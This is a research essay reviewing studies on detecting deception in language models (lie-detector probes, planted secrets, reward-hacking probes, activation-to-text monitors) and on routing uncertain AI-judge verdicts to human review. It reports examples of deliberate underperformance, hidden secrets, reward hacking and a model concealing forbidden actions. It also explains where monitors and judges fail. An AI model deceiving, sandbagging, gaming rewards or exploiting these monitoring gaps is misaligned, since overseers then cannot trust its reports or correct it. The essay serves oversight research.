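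The first obstacle for detectors of deception is that deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect fools birds without planning anything. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be planning to mislead its owner, or may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Watching whether the dog changes tactics when its owner is obviously sceptical would give some evidence of which it is. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the stick insect, so a detector that catches it may not catch a model that plans its deception.

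The second obstacle is role-play. In one test from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who must reassure the President after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false reassurance, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as in a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had most likely written prompts like these, it very often guessed an AI researcher. Gemini may have been playing a part, like an actor on stage, without trying to deceive anyone.

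A prompt can change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a belief in one conversation and assume that the model still holds it in another. If the model then says the opposite, they label this a lie, but its belief may have changed.

### Telling Gemini that it is Qwen

To illustrate the third obstacle, Smith and colleagues used instructions to tell Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. Gemini then identified itself as Qwen. Without those instructions, it identifies itself as Gemini, so the usual procedure would label the new answer a lie.

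Smith and colleagues next tried to get Gemini to stop roleplaying. After the MASK scenarios, it nearly always identified itself as Gemini again when told, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" The same prompt also worked when the instructions had said "Pretend you are Qwen." But when the instructions had stated plainly that the model was Qwen, Gemini usually kept saying it was Qwen unless the researchers interrogated it at length with convincing evidence or used something close to a jailbreak. They conclude that Gemini had probably come to believe it was Qwen, in which case its answer was honest.

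The comparison with "Pretend" is a clever control, but it doesn't quite settle the matter. A model told to pretend can stop pretending when invited to, but a model that privately took the plain instructions as a cover story to maintain might also ignore that invitation. Smith and colleagues consider obedience as an explanation and reject it, perhaps a little too firmly. If obedience remains a possible explanation, their general point is stronger, because even a careful investigation of one simple statement has left its label in doubt.

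Questioning the model usually helps to establish what it believes, provided that its answers are consistent. It helps much less when the model may be keeping up a lie, which is when it matters whether a statement is labeled deceptive or honest. Actions would be better evidence. If a coding agent deletes a file and then reports that the file was never there, its log will show the deletion. If a chatbot takes no actions, researchers have only two conflicting statements to choose between.

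Some researchers therefore try to detect lies, meaning statements the model believes to be false, without judging its intentions. This removes part of the problem, and examples of lies are much easier to collect than examples of scheming. But whether a statement counts as a lie still depends on what the model believes.

### A quarter of the labels changed

A study on Anthropic's research blog ran into these problems on a large scale. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. They built each label in three steps:

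1. They asked the model a question neutrally and recorded its answer as its belief.
2. They asked again under some kind of pressure. For example, a chess program was told that it would be shut down if it played too well, and a family's publicist was asked about a relative's conviction.
3. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 reviewed the case with full information about the correct answer and decided whether it was really a lie.

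The review changed about 25% of the labels. Many of the changes involved sycophancy, where the first two steps had counted any switch to the user's opinion as a lie. But models sometimes change their answers at random, and when there are two options, about half of those changes will match the user's opinion by chance. The review is also fallible. On samples of ten, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on every case of sycophancy, but on only 80% of factual lies and 60% of cases from games.

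Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer "did you lie?" with a single letter. They measured the results by AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen truth. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it covered, but AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, hardly better than asking an untrained model.

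Whether a detector worked on a new kind of deception seemed to depend on how closely that deception resembled, on the surface, the kind it was trained on. Training detectors on models that denied being able to read pictures made of text characters helped them detect models that played chess badly on purpose, since both kinds of model pretended to lack an ability. Detectors trained on other kinds of lies missed almost all deliberate underperformance.

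Large models did much better, even without special training. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked. But another language model had decided the labels, so some of the agreement may come from the two models interpreting conversations in the same way. In some settings, the instructions also explicitly told the model being judged to lie, which any judge who saw the instructions could notice.

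Models judged a conversation more accurately when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had lied. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may have no access to the reason for its own answer. In one setting, models picked a wrong option because it had a star beside it, then justified the choice with facts about the subject. The models may have been inventing a plausible reason, as people often do, without concealing anything. If so, these answers contain no deception for a detector to find, even though they are labeled as lies.

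### Why most alarms can be false

Hopkins and colleagues tested their detectors on equal numbers of lies and truths. Deceptive answers are probably much rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of alarms would be false. Suppose that 1 answer in 100 is deceptive, and a detector flags 95% of deceptive answers and 5% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, would be correct.

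Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few lies. If the detector caught every deceptive answer, about 17% of alarms would be right. If it still caught 95% of deceptive answers but flagged only 1% of honest ones, 49% of alarms would be right.

All of this assumes that the 95% and 5% rates, which come from labelled tests, are correct. Suppose that a quarter of the test answers labelled deceptive are actually honest answers given under pressure, and that in ordinary use every lie and one in ten honest answers are given under pressure. The table compares a detector that responds to lying with one that responds only to pressure, which flags 95% of answers given under pressure and 5% of all others.

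| Detector responds to | Catch rate in the test | False alarms in the test | Alarms that should be right, judging by the test | Alarms that are right in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 72.5% | 5% | 13% | 16% |
| Pressure | 95% | 5% | 16% | 6% |

The wrong labels make the good detector look worse than it is and the bad one look excellent, so a developer who chose by test results would choose the bad one. That detector would catch only 5% of real schemers if they lied without outside pressure.

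Testing on ordinary conversations would avoid the artificial settings, but even a very careful labeller's mistakes could distort the results. If 100 of 10,000 answers are deceptive, and the labeller recognises all of them but mislabels just 1% of the honest ones, 99 honest answers will also be labelled deceptive. A detector that catches 95% of real lies would then appear to catch about 50%.

Mistakes in setting a detector's threshold can also inflate its reported catch rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-examined a probe from Apollo Research that had reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. After they corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, the catch rate was 73.2%.

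### Games and planted secrets

Researchers can still get labels. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting in San Francisco where about 25 researchers discussed detecting deception and ranked possible tests. The top-ranked test was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task and another team, which may interrogate the model, tries to catch it. The first team knows what it trained the model to do, so the second team's conclusions can be checked.

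They also liked games of bluff such as Liar's Poker. Smith and colleagues had proposed games too, because a game can show that a detector works without anyone labelling lies. If two players are evenly matched and one starts winning more after getting the detector, it is giving that player useful information. That information might only be about the game, though. In Werewolf, where a few players secretly play the wolves, a detector could do well by identifying the wolves, since they have the most reason to lie.

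In the best attempt so far at planting known secrets, Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 versions of Qwen models to hide something. One version treats the user as a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb, and its written reasoning cites the user's sex. When asked directly about the user's sex, it answers that it has no information. The translation contradicts that answer, which is a kind of evidence that a chatbot that only converses can't provide.

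They tested four detectors on these models and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of truths passed. Guessing scores 0.50. The three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning had typically scored 0.81 to 0.85 on models merely prompted to lie.

| Detector | What it uses | Balanced accuracy on planted secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | The model's written reasoning | 0.82 |
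| "Did you lie?" probe | Internal activity after a follow-up question | 0.65 |
| Apollo's probe | Internal activity | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of yes-or-no answers | 0.50 |

The judge model had an unfair advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had used the written reasoning to confirm that the models held their secrets. They acknowledge that the problem is circular, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says requires already having some way to detect the lie. Researchers can therefore use planted secrets to test detectors only on lies that another method has caught.

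The drop in the other scores is harder to explain away. *Did you lie?* reports that the follow-up probe worked well when a prompt told a model to keep the user's sex secret, and failed only when training had instilled the secret. So even with the same secret, success on prompted lies didn't carry over to trained ones. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes a worse failure. Each of the five probes it tested got at least one unfamiliar set of examples significantly backwards, tending to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

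Partial ground truth is much better than none. It can show that a detector fails, as it did here, and help developers compare designs. It can't show that a detector will work on an AI that acquired its own reasons to deceive, because nobody has a collection of confirmed examples. Optimisation pressure would further increase the difference between the test cases and such an AI. The workshop's participants voted against expecting every new detector to come with a test of what happens when developers train against it, mostly because they considered such testing a major, separate research problem.

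### What developers use now

Developers have reasons not to wait for a perfect detector. Reading a model's written reasoning was the one detector that did well on planted secrets. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that this method may become less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

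Lindsey's team at Anthropic has therefore moved towards tools that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Some of these translate a model's internal activity into words, and Anthropic has used them to build monitors for models in use. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how to train a system that translates a language model's activations into text. One model writes a description of a set of activations, and a second model tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so it doesn't need examples labelled as deceptive or honest. In checks of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the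 model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

The labelling problem arises again in checking whether a description is true. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, and a description could contain enough information for that while misleading a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings in other ways, such as varying the prompt to see whether the model's behaviour changed as the description implied.

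Developers can also choose a target that is easier to label. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by cheating on a task. An agent's actions often show whether it copied the answer key, so researchers can label many cases without first deciding what the agent believed. Such a probe would miss other kinds of deception, but its developers can measure how often it is right.

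Anthropic also uses these tools to investigate incidents after they happen, such as a model's attempts to cover up something it wasn't allowed to do. An alarm is more likely to be correct in an investigation than in routine monitoring. If investigators already think there is an even chance that a particular answer was deceptive, an alarm from the detector with a 95% catch rate and 5% false alarms is right 95% of the time instead of 16%. This holds only if the detector is as accurate on that incident as it was in its tests, and a real incident may be very different from those tests.

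## Sending doubtful cases to slower review

Developers can accept a fast judge's verdict when the judge is confident and send the other cases to longer reasoning, a stronger model or a person.

Suppose a model marks 1,000 answers as right or wrong. It marks 800 with high confidence and gets 90% of those marks correct, but it gets only 60% correct on the other 200. Its total is 720 + 120 = 840 correct marks, or 84%. If human reviewers mark the 200 doubtful answers instead, with 85% accuracy, the total rises to 720 + 170 = 890, or 89%, and people have to look at only a fifth of the answers.

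Most of the benefit comes from choosing the right 200 answers to review. If the 200 were chosen at random, overall accuracy would reach only about 87%, even if the reviewers never made a mistake.

The system still makes 110 mistakes, and 80 of them are among the answers the judge was sure about, which reviewers never see. Perfect reviewers could therefore raise overall accuracy to at most 92%.

### Choosing a threshold with a known error rate

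Someone has to decide how confident is confident enough. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a procedure for judges that pick the better of two answers:

1. Collect about 500 pairs of answers for which people have already chosen the better one.
2. Have the judge give a verdict and a confidence for each pair.
3. Start with a very high confidence threshold and lower it in small steps. At each step, count how often the verdicts above the threshold disagree with people's choices, and calculate how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be.
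4. Stop before that upper bound exceeds the rate the developer will tolerate.
5. On new pairs, accept verdicts above the threshold and escalate the rest.

If the judge made k mistakes on the n labelled cases above the threshold, the upper bound is the largest error rate R for which

P(k or fewer mistakes in n cases, if the true rate is R) ≥ δ

Here δ is the risk the developer accepts that the guarantee will fail, set to 10% in these experiments. Suppose 400 labelled cases are above the threshold and the judge got 40 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 10%, but the upper bound on the true error rate is about 12%. A developer who wants at most 10% errors therefore has to use a stricter threshold and escalate more cases.

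Jung and colleagues applied this to a chain of three judges. The cheap Mistral-7B passes its doubtful cases to GPT-3.5, which passes the ones it doubts to GPT-4. They measured confidence by prompting each judge five times with different examples of people's choices and averaging the probabilities. The table shows how often, over 1,000 random splits of the data, several methods reached 85% agreement with people on Chatbot Arena conversations.

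| Method | Share of cases judged | Trials that reached 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, taking its confidence at face value | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold set from the observed error rate | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges, threshold set from the upper bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |

GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the three judges' verdicts. But the saving depends on how the developer measures confidence. The chain cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case when it used five prompts per judge, and about a third less when it used one. The one-prompt version still judged 60.9% of cases. These costs exclude a person's time to review the 37–39% of cases that all three judges left undecided.

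### Thinking again only when unsure

An AI judge can also do the slower review itself. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model that first names the better of two answers in a single token. If the model gives one verdict a much higher probability than the other, it stops there. Otherwise, it writes a comparison of the answers and gives a final verdict. During training, the researchers forced the initial verdict to be A in one copy of each example and B in another, so that the model would learn to correct a wrong initial verdict instead of justifying it.

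| Benchmark | One-token verdict | Reflects when unsure | Always reflects | Errors among confident verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.5% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 3.0% |
| RM-Bench | 74.8% | 81.9% | 84.2% | 12.5% |
| JudgeBench | 65.2% | 69.1% | 71.6% | 22.9% |

On average, reflecting only when unsure gave about 70% of the improvement from always reflecting. The model reflected on a third of the cases in RewardBench and two-thirds in JudgeBench, which has harder questions. In a separate comparison of thresholds, it wrote an average of about 300 tokens per case on RewardBench and 1,100 on JudgeBench at the default setting. A stricter threshold on JudgeBench used 31% more tokens, and accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.0%.

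One user asked how to build a weapon in Minecraft, a video game. The model's quick verdict was for a refusal, but with very low confidence, so it reflected and switched to the answer that explained how to make a sword. Another user asked how best to destroy an old building on their own land. The model again chose a refusal, but confidently, so it didn't reflect. When the researchers made it reflect anyway, it kept the wrong verdict. Forced reflection would have corrected 44% of the confident errors on RM-Bench, but only about 16% on the other two benchmarks. Go programs had a similar problem, because their search relied on the same network that had misjudged the position.

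### Why this doesn't contradict Kahneman and Klein

Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, so it may seem odd to use it to decide which cases need slower review. *CAMEL* supports their warning. At its default threshold, the model in effect gave a probability of at least 99.3% to every verdict it accepted without reflection, yet 22.9% of those verdicts on JudgeBench were wrong.

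But 42.9% of the model's less confident verdicts were wrong, so its confidence was still useful for sorting cases. A developer who checks the sorted cases against labels can measure the real error rate above any confidence threshold without relying on the model's own figure. Kahneman and Klein similarly recommended judging an intuition by outside evidence.

People's confidence can also indicate which of their judgments are more likely to be right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read a debate and then chose between two statements about science and technology. They were right in 61.3% of their verdicts. When their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, they were right 75% of the time, but these verdicts made up only 27.6% of the total.

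The test is valid only for cases like those it includes. A developer who checked *CAMEL*'s threshold on RewardBench would expect 3% of confident verdicts to be wrong, but would get more than seven times as many wrong on questions like JudgeBench's. Jung and colleagues tried a mild change, setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and testing them on answers from others. The guarantee still held in over 90% of trials, but the conversations all came from the same website.

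Even on similar cases, the guarantee covers only the average. The 90% accuracy in the example could combine 92% on 750 answers in English with 60% on 50 answers in Swahili. Jung and colleagues also assume that disagreement becomes more common as confidence falls. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* points out that this assumption can fail in practice, and proposes training a separate model to estimate confidence.

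Training a language model against the judge is a more serious problem, because it favours answers that the judge confidently but wrongly approves, and those never reach a reviewer. Similarly, a rule that escalated KataGo's doubtful positions would usually have missed the ring attack until it was too late. Developers who train against a judge would have to keep labelling new answers from the current model and reset the threshold each time.

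The labels also have to be right. Jung and colleagues guarantee only agreement with people's preferences. If hurried raters approve most well-argued wrong answers, a judge can satisfy the guarantee by approving them too. In *LLJ Cards*, a checklist for people who use language models as judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that matching a chosen reference covers only one aspect of validity, and they ask whether the test set included hard cases. The same mathematics would work if the labels recorded outcomes instead of preferences, such as whether a program passed its tests, and the guarantee would then be much more useful.

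### Auditing the confident verdicts

Reviewers see only doubtful cases, so developers need another way to find the 80 confident errors. The simplest is to review a random sample of confident verdicts too. Suppose auditors recheck 100 of them each week. They will find about ten mistakes if the judge is still 90% right, and about 20 if its accuracy has fallen to 80%. If they investigate whenever they find 16 or more, they would detect that drop in a given week about 87% of the time, with a false alarm in about 4% of weeks when accuracy is still 90%.

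Auditors have to sample verdicts at random. If they choose only verdicts that look suspicious, they will miss mistakes that look fine and won't be able to estimate the overall error rate. Retraining the judge only on escalated cases would cause a similar problem, because those cases are a filtered sample, like the personnel manager's recruits.

Small audits often miss rare flaws. If one in 100 confident verdicts has a particular flaw, an audit of 100 verdicts will miss it about 37% of the time. That may be acceptable for a judge that only evaluates finished answers, but if a judge's verdicts are used to train a model, training could make the flaw common before auditors find it.

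### How a suggestion can mislead a reviewer

Auditors and reviewers should probably reach their own verdict before they see the judge's, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Psychologists call this automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested it with 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results:

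| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The researchers simulated the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong, so the figures don't show how often this happens in hospitals.

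*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes between people following wrong advice from an AI and people failing to act because the AI didn't prompt them to. Escalation can cause both errors. A reviewer who sees the judge's verdict may follow it even when it is wrong, and a team that relies on the judge to flag problems may stop looking for the ones it misses.

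Reviewers may be especially likely to defer to an AI on the cases a judge escalates. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check. It also reports that explaining the AI's decision doesn't consistently help and can increase trust in wrong advice.

### Which help made raters more accurate

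*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) combined escalation with help for the reviewers. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. Careful human raters had already labelled the sentences. An AI rater searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as the AI rater's confidence.

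The AI rater was 87.7% accurate over the whole set, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was 60.5% accurate and the human majority was 71.3% accurate. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

They then tried nine ways of helping raters with the doubtful sentences, each with a separate group, and compared these groups with one that had no help. The table shows the main methods.

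| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
| The AI's verdict alone | More accurate | No clear change |
| The AI's verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
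| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the AI's full reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, the best result of any group. They lost this advantage because they also followed the AI when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned of this kind of over-reliance, in which a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer always defers to the AI.

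Only the search results with quotations significantly improved accuracy across all the doubtful sentences. With them, raters were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% without help, and they did no worse when the AI was wrong. Raters got better cues from the quotations and still drew their own conclusions. Total accuracy rose to 91.3% when a majority of raters with this help decided the doubtful sentences.

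Some of that last improvement may come from practice, because raters from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the more experienced raters were right 82.7% of the time on the whole set without help, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the doubtful sentences, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which makes the result look slightly better than it would on new sentences.

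By their figures, the AI misjudged roughly 125 of the sentences it was confident about. The best version of the system made about 167 mistakes in total, so three-quarters of them were on sentences it never sent to a person.

### Debate and critique

A reviewer could also judge a debate in which two AI systems defend opposite answers. Each system is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so that the reviewer can supervise systems that know more than the reviewer does.

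Carro and colleagues tested this with 507 people in several experiments. The researchers chose unfamiliar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and made sure about half of the participants began with a false belief. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

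This result is encouraging but modest. People guessing between two statements would be right half the time, and the group that read debates started about ten points lower than the other group, so it had more room to improve. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller improvement of 6.9% on disputed claims about COVID-19, and it also found no improvement from a single adviser.

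AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, made no significant difference to four other leading models, and lowered the accuracy of the small Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. In earlier experiments they describe, debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but didn't consistently help when the judge had the same information. This pattern makes sense, because debaters who quote a hidden text give the judge new cues.

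*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic clearly improved the verdicts in three of five model pairings, mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions, and made no difference in the other two.

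The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less when it had a critic. That looks a lot like automation bias in a model. Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. They also found that further rounds of rebuttal added no benefit beyond that of a single critique, so a developer who wants to try this can start with a single critique.

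### Reviewers who know no more than the judge

Escalation improves accuracy only if the reviewers do better than the judge on the cases they receive. In the example with 1,000 answers, reviewers who get 60% of the 200 doubtful cases right leave overall accuracy at 84%, and reviewers who get 50% right lower it to 82%.

The cases that models decline to judge may well be hard for people too. When Jung and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair of answers, an average of 90% chose the more popular answer on pairs the models had judged, but only 82% did on pairs the models had declined to judge. In some of those pairs, neither answer may be better, even if more people like one of them. The developer could record how people split or leave the pair out of training, which seems more honest than asking one more person and treating the reply as the truth.

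Extra time helps when there is evidence the first judge didn't examine. A rater with an hour can read the whole story, and a mathematician can check the doubtful step in a proof. But a psychiatrist with an hour still won't learn what happened to the person who received the chatbot's answer, and a researcher who rereads a safety proposal still can't observe the AI system it is meant for. If reviewers lack the cues or have never learned from outcomes, escalation makes the verdict slower and more expensive but no more reliable. It may also do harm, because a verdict that a person has reviewed looks more trustworthy than one that a model produced in a second.
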